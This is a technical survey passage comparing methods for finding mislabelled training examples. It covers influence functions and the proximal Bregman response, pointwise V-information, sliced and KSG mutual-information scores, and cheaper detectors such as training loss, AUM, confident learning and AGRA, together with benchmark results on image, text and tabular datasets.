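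Part of the problem was the retraining. When Basu and colleagues trained an ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing any examples, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily swamp the effect of removing one example among 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, later re-examined these experiments and studied the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions.

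Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) gave the most useful reply in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, which divides the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining starts from fresh weights, whereas an influence function describes a small change around the trained ones. The second comes from the damping term λ, which is added in practice to make the Hessian invertible and holds the weights near their current values. The third arises because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer. Only the last two are approximation errors, one from treating the network as linear and the other from inverting the Hessian approximately. In every network they tested, the first three parts were much larger than the last two.

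They concluded that influence functions give a good answer to a different question. Start from the trained weights w, and look for new weights v that minimize

average over j of D(f(xⱼ; v), f(xⱼ; w)) − (1/n) · loss(v, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖².

The first term, a Bregman divergence, penalizes any change in the predictions on the training set. For the usual losses, this is equivalent to training on the network's own predictions instead of the labels. The second term pushes up the loss on example i, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They removed 20 random training examples from a subset of MNIST, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three kinds of measured change in test loss. The table gives the Pearson correlation first and the Spearman correlation second.

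| Network | PBRF | Retraining from the trained weights | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With only 20 examples per network, each retraining figure is very uncertain, but the contrast with the PBRF column is too large to be due to chance. Researchers have largely accepted the reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its influence estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining.

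The PBRF is arguably suited to finding wrong labels, because it measures, in effect, how easily the network could stop predicting an example's label while keeping its other predictions. Dropping a right label would also disturb the predictions on similar examples, which support that label, whereas a wrong label usually has no such support. Bae and colleagues list finding mislabelled examples among the uses of the PBRF. But this doesn't make influence functions a measure of unique information, which depends on what the network would have learned without the example. The PBRF starts from a network that has already learned it.

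### Ranking with an inaccurate estimate

A score can predict the effect of retraining poorly and still separate wrong labels from right ones. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, and that wrong labels average two within-group standard deviations higher than right ones, both in the true effect of retraining and in the estimate. Suppose also that within each group the estimate is unrelated to the true effect. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the overall correlation between estimate and truth is only about 0.26, yet the estimate has an AUROC of 0.92. The correlation is low because the estimate doesn't predict the order within each group, which hardly matters for finding errors.

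A search for errors needs only the top of the ranking, and some evidence suggests that influence estimates are more accurate there. In the small MNIST network with weight decay, Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate for the most influential training images and much worse for images at the 30th percentile. However, their poor results for ResNet-50 also came from top-ranked images, so we can't assume the same for large networks.

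Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, tested both the accuracy of influence scores and their use in detecting mislabelled examples. They trained networks on 100 random halves of a dataset and checked how well the scores predicted the outputs, which gave rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.50 on four image datasets. Yet when they ranked the original MNIST images by self-influence, they judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. This is a small sample, the count includes ambiguous digits as well as errors, and they did not compare these images with the 20 that had the highest training loss. The result does show that a mediocre estimate can rank odd images at the top.

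The clearest detection figures come from *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026), which relabelled 20% of the 9s in MNIST as 4s and trained a network with three convolutional layers on the 4s and 9s. With only the diagonal of the Hessian, a cut-off of 0.5 caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged 0.40% of the others, or roughly 1,070 real errors and 42 false alarms. This is far better than TracIn's result on CIFAR-10, but the task is much easier and the method needs a test set with correct labels. Instead of self-influence, it averages each training image's influence on the test images that the network gets wrong. This also gives the score a sign, so it can distinguish an example that makes the predictions worse from one that merely changes them, which neither self-influence nor F-SI can do.

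Their second experiment used chest X-rays and a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights. They computed the Hessian for the last layer only. They changed 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative, and the examples with changed labels again tended to score higher.

### Lowering the cost further

Using only the Hessian's diagonal or the model's last layer is the simplest way to reduce the computation that influence functions need. Zhu and Cangelosi also describe EK-FAC, which keeps more of the curvature. It approximates each layer's Hessian by combining two smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC needs two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices and a list of corrected scaling factors, instead of a matrix with a million rows and a million columns. After this preparation, scoring an example takes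 little more than computing its gradient, with no separate iterative calculation. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is also more accurate than the iterative method for large models. But their proof assumes that the approximation gets the principal directions of the curvature exactly right and errs only in the amount of curvature along them, which generally isn't true.

The scores can also be predicted instead of computed each time. *DiffInf* (2026), which deals with label errors in facial attributes, computes self-influence from saved checkpoints, as TracIn does, and marks the examples whose scores fall in a chosen top percentage. A small network then learns to predict from an image and its label whether the example belongs to that group. Gradients over many checkpoints are therefore needed only once, to produce the predictor's training data. The predictor does not identify the true label,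 and it learns any mistakes in the self-influence scores.

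## Measuring how well an input predicts its label

F-SI, LSI and self-influence all measure how an example affects a model. Another group of scores measures how well the example's input predicts its label. A model trained on other photographs would probably predict "cat" for a photograph of a cat, so the example scores high if it is labelled "cat" and low if it is labelled "truck". Suspicious examples are therefore at the bottom of these rankings, not the top.

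### Pointwise V-information

Mutual information, the standard measure from information theory, is the average amount by which seeing the input reduces uncertainty about the label. It doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. Encrypting a set of film reviews doesn't change the mutual information between text and label, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a classifier would learn almost nothing from the encrypted text. In 2019, Xu and colleagues proposed V-information, which measures only the information that a given family of models, V, can use. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) turned this into a score for single examples, called pointwise V-information (PVI).

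The method trains two models. One, g′, learns to predict labels from inputs. The other, g, trains on the same labels but sees an empty string in place of every input, so all it can learn is how common each label is. For an example with input x and label y,

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′[x](y) and g[∅](y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the label.

With two equally common classes, g gives each label a probability of 0.5, and −log₂ 0.5 is 1 bit. If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits. If g′ gives it 0.05, the PVI is 1 + log₂ 0.05, or about −3.3 bits. PVI cannot exceed 1 bit here, but it has no lower limit. A negative score means the label looks less likely with the input than without it.

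When the classes are equally common, the second term is the same for every example, so PVI ranks examples exactly as the log loss of g′ does. Suppose instead that 95% of the X-rays in a dataset are labelled "healthy" and 5% "diseased", and that g′ gives one image's label a probability of 0.05. If the label is "diseased", the PVI is 0, because the image has not changed the probability of that label. If the label is "healthy", the PVI is about −4.2 bits, although the log loss is the same. Someone who searches from the bottom of the PVI ranking will therefore tend to find wrong "healthy" labels well before wrong "diseased" ones, unless they rank each class separately.

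Ethayarajh and colleagues report that predictions start to go wrong at about 0.5 bits in all three of the language datasets they compared. This cut-off does not apply generally, because it depends partly on the number of classes. A model cannot predict the wrong class while it gives the labelled class more than half of the probability. A probability of one half corresponds to 0 bits with two equally common classes, about 0.6 bits with three and about 2.3 bits with ten.

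### Why the model must not have seen the example

A network that has memorized a wrong label might give it a probability of 0.99. In the two-class case, the example's PVI would then be 0.99 bits, almost the maximum, and the mislabelled example would look like one of the best in the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore computed PVI on held-out examples, which g′ had not trained on.

Overfitting distorts held-out scores too, though less severely. In one experiment, four language models were trained for ten epochs on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. By the tenth epoch, the average information on held-out pairs was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had declined only slightly. The models had started to give the right labels less probability long before they began to predict wrong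 ones, so it is better to stop training early.

Five-fold cross-validation can score a whole training set this way. It splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. This takes five training runs, and every example gets its score from a model that never trained on it. The model without inputs hardly needs training, since its predictions can be calculated by counting labels. Confident learning, a widely used method for finding wrong labels, starts from the same held-out probabilities. Each model trains on only 80% of the data, but this may not matter much in a large dataset. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the same average information from 80% of the training data as from all of it.

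Cross-validation keeps an example's own label out of training, but not the other wrong labels. If 30% of a group of similar images have the same wrong label, a well-calibrated model will give that label a probability of about 0.3. With two classes, the wrong labels then score −0.74 bits instead of −3.3 and are much harder to tell from merely difficult examples. Duplicates are a worse problem, because if two copies of an image have the same wrong label and fall into different parts, the model can memorize the label from one copy and use it to predict the other. Copies should therefore stay in the same part.

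Systematic errors can get high scores. In a hate-speech dataset, the full text of a post gave BERT, a language model from 2018, 0.724 bits about the label. After Ethayarajh and colleagues removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. They found that words from African-American English helped predict the label "offensive" even when the writer did not use them offensively. A harmless post that contains such a word and is labelled "offensive" will therefore tend to have a high PVI, and a search for low scores will miss it.

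Small datasets also introduce estimation errors. According to *Ordered V-information Growth* (2025), V-information estimated from finite data can be too high, and corrected estimates can be too low if the models are complex. These errors matter more for judging a dataset as a whole than for ranking its examples, since an error that shifts every score equally leaves the order unchanged.

### The lowest scores in two language datasets

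Ethayarajh and colleagues used BERT to score the test sets of SNLI and CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. They judged some of the ten lowest-scoring examples in each set to be mislabelled. They didn't count the errors in the rest of either set, so we can't tell what share of all the errors they found.

The ten CoLA scores range from −4.6 to −2.6 bits. One of the ten sentences is "Cynthia chewed.", which is labelled "ungrammatical" although "chew" does not need an object. The SNLI scores are lower, from −10.0 to −7.6 bits. With three equally common classes, −10 bits means the model gave the label a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

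One SNLI pair describes a woman laughing, then states that she is not laughing. Its label, "entailment", is plainly wrong, and it scores −7.9 bits. Another pair says that women are enjoying table tennis, then that they are playing ping pong. It is correctly labelled "entailment" but scores even lower, at −8.7 bits, apparently because BERT failed to connect the two names for the game. Someone checking the lowest scores first would reach this correct label before the wrong one. A label scores low when the model gives it a low probability, which can happen even when the label is correct.

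PVI varies less between training runs than F-SI does. On SNLI, PVI scores from BERT models trained with different random seeds had correlations of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.36 for F-SI, although the comparison is rough because the datasets and networks differ. Correlations between scores from different language models were above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, where scores are noisier because BERT can extract less information from the sentences. Examples on which human annotators disagreed had lower PVI on average, so a low score may also indicate an example without a clear answer.

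### Estimating information from features

For known probabilities, the score of a single example would be its pointwise mutual information,

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] = log [p(y | x) / p(y)].

PVI has the same form but uses the probabilities of trained models instead of the true ones. Other methods estimate the densities directly from the data, without training a classifier for the purpose, but this is very difficult when x has hundreds of dimensions. In *Sliced Mutual Information*, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021) proposed projecting the data onto random lines, measuring the mutual information on each line and averaging the results. Shelvia Wongso, Rohan Ghosh and Mehul Motani introduced a version for single examples in 2023, called pointwise sliced mutual information.

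Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, describe how to compute it. The input is a set of features from a hidden layer of a network, which takes one forward pass per example. For each random direction θ, the method projects all the features onto θ and fits a Gaussian to each class along that line. It then compares how densely the example's own class fills the spot where the example lands with how densely all the classes together fill it. The score is the average log ratio,

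average over θ of log [p(θᵀx | y) / p(θᵀx)].

If two equally common classes are centred at −1 and +1 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, an example at +1 scores 0.82 bits with the label of the nearer class and −2.07 bits with the other label. Along a direction where the classes overlap completely, it scores 0 bits with either label. If half of the directions were of each kind, its average scores with the two labels would be 0.41 and −1.03 bits.

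In practice, most directions barely separate the classes. If two classes have centres four standard deviations apart in a 512-dimensional space, with equal spread in every direction, their centres are typically only about 0.18 standard deviations apart along a random line. The scores are therefore small, and stable estimates require many directions. Dentan's *psmi*, a software package for this score, adds directions in blocks of 500 until the lowest 5% of scores differ by less than 5% from their values with half as many directions.

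The averaging also introduces a bias. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, showed that sliced mutual information can rise when a transformation discards information and repeats what is left across many coordinates. They also showed that, for two Gaussian vectors with matching coordinates, it falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, even when each vector almost completely determines the other. This happens because the method projects each vector onto a random direction, and the two directions rarely match. A class label needs no projection, so that cause is absent here. But the bias towards repetition remains, so a pattern that appears in many features will count for more than an equally predictive one in a single feature.

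*Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks* (Wongso, Ghosh and Motani, 2025) compared PVI, pointwise mutual information and the sliced score on image classifiers. PVI was the best of the three at indicating which of a classifier's predictions were wrong. This is only indirect evidence that PVI is useful for data cleaning, which checks the dataset's labels rather than a classifier's predictions.

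### Random labels and damaged images in MNIST

Yang and Weng (2025), in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, tested information scores on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They first compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. On these numbers they used the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger (KSG) estimator, which works by counting neighbours. For N examples, the score of example i is

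ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(nₓ + 1) − ψ(n_y + 1).

Here k is a number of neighbours chosen in advance. The radius is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour, measured on input and label together. The counts nₓ and n_y are the numbers of examples within that radius when distance is measured on the input alone and on the label alone. The digamma function ψ is close to the logarithm for large numbers, so the score is roughly log[kN/(nₓn_y)].

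Suppose k is 5, each digit has 6,000 images and only images with the same label count as neighbours. For a clear 7 among other correctly labelled 7s, the nearest images nearly all have the same label, so nₓ is about 5 and the score is about log 10, or 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the same image is labelled "2", the radius may have to grow until it takes in 500 images before five of them are labelled "2", which gives a score of log 0.1, or −2.3. An example doesn't count as its own neighbour, so this estimator needs no cross-validation.

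Yang and Weng changed 20%, 50% and 80% of the labels to random wrong digits. As the noise rate rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the average score fell from 1.22 to 0.53. Theory predicts nearly the same values. If every image fully determined its true digit and all digits were equally common, the exact scores in nats would be as follows.

| Noise rate | Right label | Wrong label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
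| 0.2 | 2.08 | −1.50 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.04 |

The average score therefore roughly indicates how many labels are wrong, at least when the errors are random. Scores for wrong labels stay below zero at all three noise rates, but the gap between them and scores for right labels shrinks from 3.6 nats to 0.8, so estimation errors become more likely to mix up the two groups. With 5% of the labels changed, Yang and Weng found that mislabelled images consistently had negative scores. They did not report AUROC at any noise rate.

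Yang and Weng then trained a logistic regression on the highest-scoring images. Its test accuracy was up to 15% better than with the same number of randomly chosen images. Choosing the best images within each digit gave steadier results than choosing from the whole dataset, because it kept the classes balanced. When few labels were wrong, training on all the images worked well, and filtering only let them use fewer images without losing accuracy. Random selection is a weak baseline, since at a noise rate of 0.5 half of the selected images are mislabelled. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and one simple classifier, and they leave comparisons with stronger baselines to future work.

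Yang and Weng also altered some of the images without changing their labels. Digits warped beyond recognition received low scores, while strong pixel noise, slight rotation and rescaling hardly changed the scores. They welcome this, because a filter based on the score will not remove harmless variations. However, the autoencoder may partly explain the result, since compression tends to discard pixel noise before it reaches the estimator. The score also cannot show whether the label or the image is at fault, because the image fails to predict the label for both a warped 7 and a mislabelled 7.

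### Why the same wrong label scores low here and high elsewhere

A wrong label shares little information with its input, often a negative amount, yet it gives the weights a lot of unique information. Both happen because a model trained on the other examples would not have predicted the label. In linear regression, an example's leave-one-out score is proportional to its leverage times the squared error that a model trained without the example makes on it. If the noise level is fixed, the log-probability this model assigns to the label falls in proportion to the same squared error. A large error therefore lowers PVI and raises unique information.

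Feldman and Zhang's memorization score is related to PVI in a similar way. If a network memorizes all its training examples, an example's score is close to 1 minus the probability the network would give its label if trained without that example. With c equally common classes, that is about 1 − 2^PVI/c. With two classes, a PVI of 0.85 bits corresponds to a memorization score of 0.1, and a PVI of −3.3 bits to 0.95.

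Dentan and colleagues used the relation to predict memorization. They paused the fine-tuning of language models with seven billion weights once the median training loss had fallen by 95%, when the models had learned the common patterns but not yet memorized the odd examples. They then computed the sliced score from the last layer and predicted that the models would memorize the examples scoring zero or less. The predictions proved highly accurate when checked later with a membership inference attack, which tests whether a model was trained on a given example. The training loss at the same early point could predict memorization even better with a carefully chosen cut-off, but the sliced score worked with a cut-off of zero and needed no tuning.

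The two kinds of score can disagree because of leverage. An example with leverage 0.5 whose label the other examples predict with an error of 0.2 has the same leave-one-out score as one with leverage 0.02 and an error of 1. The first is rare but predictable. It might be the only opera review in a collection of film reviews, with an opening line that calls the performance superb. Its PVI is high because that line reveals the verdict, and its unique information may also be high because no other review contains its vocabulary. A low PVI threshold would not flag it, but a search for high unique information might.

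The two scores disagree in the opposite way on meaningless text. Kaiser and colleagues added passages of *lorem ipsum* dummy text to a collection of film reviews and gave them random labels. The LSI of these passages clustered around an intermediate value, while real reviews with wrong labels scored higher. In a regression with labels 0 and 1, the best prediction for a meaningless passage is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25, compared with nearly 1 for a clear review with the wrong label. The passages also resemble one another, so each one's leverage falls as their number grows, and with enough of them their unique information would be unremarkable. Their PVI would stay near zero however many there were, because the text never predicts the label. PVI is therefore the better of the two at detecting useless text when there is a lot of it.

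### How far the scores agree in practice

Kaiser and colleagues also computed the sliced score in the test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that showed only a weak correlation between LSI and F-SI. The sliced score correlated strongly with LSI and hardly at all with F-SI. They present these results as scatter plots without stating the correlation coefficients.

Kaiser and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to compounding approximation errors. Randomness in training probably contributes too. On the cat and dog images, F-SI scores from different random starts correlated at only 0.36. With a correlation that low, F-SI's correlation with a score that doesn't share the same start can hardly exceed 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

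The direction of the strong correlation is harder to explain. The paper describes it as positive and attributes it to the link between the KL divergence and pointwise mutual information. But LSI measures information between an example and the weights, while the sliced score measures information between an input and its label. By the argument above, the correlation should be negative, since a typical image has a predictable label and little effect on the weights. Taken literally, a positive correlation would mean that the images with the most predictable labels changed the model most, which contradicts the paper's finding that mislabelled examples have high LSI. The paper's version of the sliced score may have the opposite sign. Anyone who uses these scores can check the direction in their own software by deliberately changing a few labels and seeing which end of the ranking those examples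 move to.

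## How well the scores find wrong labels, compared with other detectors

After training a model, anyone can look for wrong labels by checking the examples with the highest training loss first. This takes almost no extra compute, so an informativeness score has to beat it to be worth computing. Koh and Liang compared self-influence with training loss on spam emails, using a simple model, and self-influence did better. The tests of F-SI and LSI on wrong labels did not include this baseline. Researchers have compared several other detectors that need little compute with each other much more thoroughly.

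### Five cheaper detectors

The training loss of an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The loss takes one forward pass to compute, but it falls almost to zero once the model has memorized the label.

Pleiss and colleagues (2020) proposed the area under the margin (AUM), which is an example's average margin over all epochs (passes through the data). The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest logit of any other class, where logits are the numbers a classifier computes for each class and then converts into probabilities. It is negative when the model prefers another class. Because AUM averages over the whole of training, a wrong label that took the network a long time to learn has a low AUM even if the network has learned it by the end. The method only needs the logits from one ordinary training run. To choose a cut-off,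 they move some examples into an invented extra class, where their labels are certainly wrong, and look at the AUMs of these examples. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that this works if invented errors behave like real ones.

Like PVI, confident learning (Northcutt et al., 2021) starts from held-out probabilities, but it sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" among the examples labelled "dog". Suppose this is 0.6, because dogs are hard to recognize, and the threshold for "cat" is 0.9. The method counts an image labelled "cat" as a likely error if its probability of being a dog is 0.65, but it doesn't count an image labelled "dog" with a 0.65 probability of being a cat, because 0.65 is below the cat threshold. From these counts, it estimates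 how many cats are labelled "dog", and does the same for every other pair of classes, so the user knows how many examples to flag.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) notes that AUM and confident learning rely on models trained on the corrupted labels. Like TracIn, they therefore miss errors that are common enough for the model to learn as a pattern.

Nearest-neighbour detectors go back to the 1970s. For each example, they find the examples with the most similar features, say ten, and flag it if most of these have a different label. With features from an existing network, this takes one forward pass per example and a search for neighbours, but no training. The method works badly when errors are very common. If 58% of labels are wrong at random, a correctly labelled image will often have six or more neighbours with other labels, and by simple counting, the method should flag about 83% of all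 examples. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports testing it at this noise rate, where it flagged 85%.

AGRA, which Sedova, Zellinger and Roth introduced in 2023, computes the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the loss on one example and the average gradient over a random batch of others. A low or negative value means that a training step on the example would undo what the model learns from the others. Self-influence grows with the length of the gradient, whereas AGRA depends only on its direction. The cosine is informative only while the model is still learning. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all examples sum to zero, so the sum over the others points exactly opposite to each example's own gradient, whether its label is right or wrong. AGRA avoids this problem because it was designed to run during training.

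| Detector | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | A trained model | One forward pass per example |
| AUM | Logits from every epoch | Almost nothing beyond the training run |
| Confident learning | Held-out probabilities | Four or five extra training runs |
| Nearest neighbours | Features, preferably from a network that has not seen the labels | One forward pass per example and a search |
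| AGRA | Gradients during training | One backward pass per example |
| PVI | Held-out probabilities and label frequencies | Four or five extra training runs |
| F-SI | Gradient products for every pair of examples | Grows as the cube of the number of examples |
| LSI | Features from a frozen network | One retraining of a small probe model per example |

### Nineteen text and tabular tasks

The largest of these comparisons is the benchmark that George and colleagues published in October 2024. It has 19 classification tasks, ten with text and nine with tabular data. The datasets range in size from about 1,900 examples to 200,000.

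George and colleagues made two noisy versions of each task. In the first, every example had a 30% chance of getting a new label drawn at random from all the classes. The draw can return the true label, so only about 15% of labels end up wrong in the 15 of 19 tasks that have two classes. In the second, the labels came from automatic labelling rules. A rule might, for example, mark every message containing the word "free" as spam. They combined the rules' votes to label each example and dropped the examples that no rule covered. Between 3% and 50% of the resulting labels were wrong, depending on the task.

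The benchmark covered ten detectors, including training loss, AUM, confident learning, AGRA, TracIn and self-influence, but not F-SI, LSI or PVI. The detectors ran on a linear model with kernel features and on gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Neither is a deep network, and the texts were represented as weighted word counts, so the results are weak evidence of how the detectors would behave on a fine-tuned language model. The study involved training about three million models, because the settings of the detector, the final classifier and the cut-off all varied.

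George and colleagues judged each detector by four criteria:

- the AUROC of its ranking;
- how evenly the classes were represented after filtering;
- the test loss of a new classifier after removing the lowest-ranked examples;
- the test loss after correcting the labels of the lowest-ranked 10%.

No detector was clearly best, but on most tasks, correcting the 10% of examples that looked most suspicious lowered the test loss more than correcting a random 10%. AGRA gave the most consistent results, but the detectors' results overlapped widely, and the best detector changed from task to task. The detectors' order might also change with more tuning, which George and colleagues say they could not do for every method.

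Removing suspicious examples was less reliable than correcting them. Removal usually improved the classifier when George and colleagues chose the cut-off and other settings on validation data with correct labels, although a few detectors did no better than random removal. When the validation data had the same kind of errors as the training data, the improvement disappeared, and in most cases the best cut-off appeared to be one that removed nothing. For example, if a rule marks every validation message containing "free" as spam, a classifier that makes the same mistake will look accurate. Filtering therefore needs some clean labels, and George and colleagues ask why anyone who has them would use them only to choose a cut-off and not to train the classifier.

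A better ranking led to only a slightly better classifier. Two detectors with the same AUROC can make different mistakes, and it matters which correct examples a filter removes. George and colleagues suspect that class balance is part of the reason. Most detectors removed proportionally more examples from the smaller classes, which are harder to learn and so look more suspicious. Filtering each class separately to correct this helped on some tasks, hurt on others and often made little difference.

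Every detector worked better on tasks where the underlying model classified better. Detection was also usually better with linear models than with boosted trees. Someone with limited time might therefore gain more from improving the classifier than from trying another score.

### Why uniform noise is a poor test

George and colleagues compared how well detectors did on the two versions of each task, one with uniform random noise in the labels and the other with realistic errors from labelling rules. They found no clear correlation between a detector's performance on the two versions.

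Filtering also worked less well on the rule errors for most tasks. This comparison is not quite fair, because the rules mislabelled about 21% of examples on average in the two-class tasks, compared with 15% for the uniform noise. The missing correlation is more serious, because it means researchers cannot use uniform noise to choose the best detector, as they still could if the two kinds of error differed only in difficulty.

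Wrong labels produced by labelling rules are hard for all these methods to find, because the methods detect labels that contradict the rest of the data, and these labels agree with it. For example, the rule about "free" gives the label "spam" to a genuine message from a friend who is free on Friday. Many other messages containing the word have the same label, so the model learns the connection early and the example has a small loss and a high margin. Its neighbours agree with its label, and its gradient points the same way as theirs. A held-out model also predicts "spam", so the example has a high PVI, and removing it changes little, so it has a low F-SI.

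The objection applies to much of the evidence for informativeness scores. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tested F-SI on wrong labels, they used only uniform noise, as did Yang and Weng for pointwise mutual information. Kaiser and colleagues also tested LSI on human labels, where the gap in scores between right and wrong labels was smaller. TracIn's result on CIFAR-10 is better evidence than most, because Garima and colleagues changed each label to the wrong class that a model scored highest.

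### Human errors in images, before and after memorization

Li and colleagues compared loss, self-influence, TracIn and confident learning on the same networks and examples, using both human label errors and uniform noise. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks for 40 epochs, by which time the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. They then scored 5,000 training images with each method and repeated everything five times. The table gives the AUROC for one of the networks, a small vision transformer. The first three rows use CIFAR-10N, which has several sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 with different error rates. CIFAR-100N is the 100-class equivalent.

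| Labels | Share wrong | Loss, final model | Self-influence, final model | TracIn, five checkpoints | Held-out probability | Loss after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined | 8.3% | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 16.5% | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20.3% | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
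| CIFAR-10, uniform | 58.4% | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.932 |

On the final model, self-influence is never more than 0.001 better than the loss and is usually slightly worse. Self-influence here is TracIn-style, the squared length of the gradient at one checkpoint, so the result does not cover the version with the inverse Hessian. Self-influence and the loss should agree because the gradient and the loss both shrink as the network memorizes a label.

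TracIn does far better than either, but it also uses earlier checkpoints. Given one early checkpoint, the plain loss beats TracIn in all six rows. On the noisiest human labels, the loss has an AUROC of 0.980 after two epochs and 0.757 after 40. This drop of 0.22 is much larger than any difference between loss and self-influence at the same point in training. It supports the suspicion that TracIn beat influence functions in its original test mostly because of when the gradients were taken.

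The column of held-out probabilities is also the closest thing here to a test of PVI. Li and colleagues computed these probabilities for confident learning by training four more models, each of which left out a quarter of the data. Because the classes are about equally common, PVI from the same models would rank the images in nearly the same order. Its AUROC would be about 0.93 on CIFAR-100N and between 0.97 and 1.00 on the CIFAR-10 labels. This is very good, but the loss after two epochs is slightly better in every row and needs no extra training. The held-out models trained for ten epochs each, and stopping them earlier might have closed the gap.

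Two epochs will not be the right moment for every dataset. On photographs of 101 dishes, with 40% of the labels wrong at random, the networks predicted only about half of their training labels after two epochs. Li and colleagues' own detector then flagged many correct labels that the networks had not learned yet.

That detector, the label-swap audit, is meant for when only the final model is available. It computes an example's gradient in the last few blocks of the network, takes the absolute value of every entry and divides by the total. This removes the size of the gradient, which memorization has shrunk, and leaves the pattern of which weights the example would change most. The audit compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class, finds the closest class other than the labelled one, and recomputes the gradient with that class as the label. If the new pattern fits the new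 class better than the original pattern fit the labelled class, the audit flags the example.

On the noisiest human labels, this gives an AUROC of 0.965, while the loss from the same final model gives only 0.757. Auditing 5,000 images took 14 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes for the four extra training runs of confident learning. The final model's gradients therefore still contain a good deal of information about wrong labels, but self-influence misses it because it measures only the gradients' size. Ignoring the signs of the entries was also necessary, since keeping them lowered the AUROC to 0.765. AGRA keeps the signs, so it might do poorly on a network that has memorized its labels, but Li and colleagues did not include it.

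The audit also performed best when errors followed a pattern. In one test, Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to a single similar class. The audit's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.71 for TracIn, 0.69 for held-out probabilities and 0.59 for the final loss. A held-out model trained on such data should learn to give the true class a probability of about 0.6 and the wrong one about 0.4, so the two are hard to tell apart. The classes stay equally common in this test, so PVI would do about as badly as held-out probabilities.

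They also retrained the networks after removing suspicious examples, in 11 settings with noisy labels. About 94% of the examples the audit removed had wrong labels, and average test accuracy was 90.2%. Confident learning removed more examples, 85% of them with wrong labels, and accuracy was 90.3%. When they removed the same number of examples as the audit but chose those with the highest final loss, 75% had wrong labels and accuracy was 85.8%. More precise rankings improved accuracy only up to a point, much as George and colleagues found with simpler models.

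### Averaging over the training run

Averaging the loss over the whole training run avoids having to guess the best moment to measure it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested many detectors on five image datasets and seven tabular ones, with both artificial and real errors. The detectors differed in three ways: whether the model had trained on the example, how they measured disagreement with the label, and how they combined measurements from different epochs. The paper compared them by the share of wrong labels that remain after someone checks as many examples as there are wrong labels.

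No combination was best everywhere, but one was consistently near the top. It averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs, then takes the log of the ratio between the strongest other class and the labelled one. AUM averages logits, which have no upper limit, so a few very confident epochs late in training can outweigh the early ones. Suppose a mislabelled example has a margin of −2 for three epochs and, once memorized, +10 for seven. Its average margin is 6.4, higher than that of a correctly labelled example with a steady margin of 6. With two classes, the average probabilities of the given labels are 0.74 for the mislabelled example and 0.998 for the correctly labelled one, so averaging probabilities correctly ranks the mislabelled example as more suspect.

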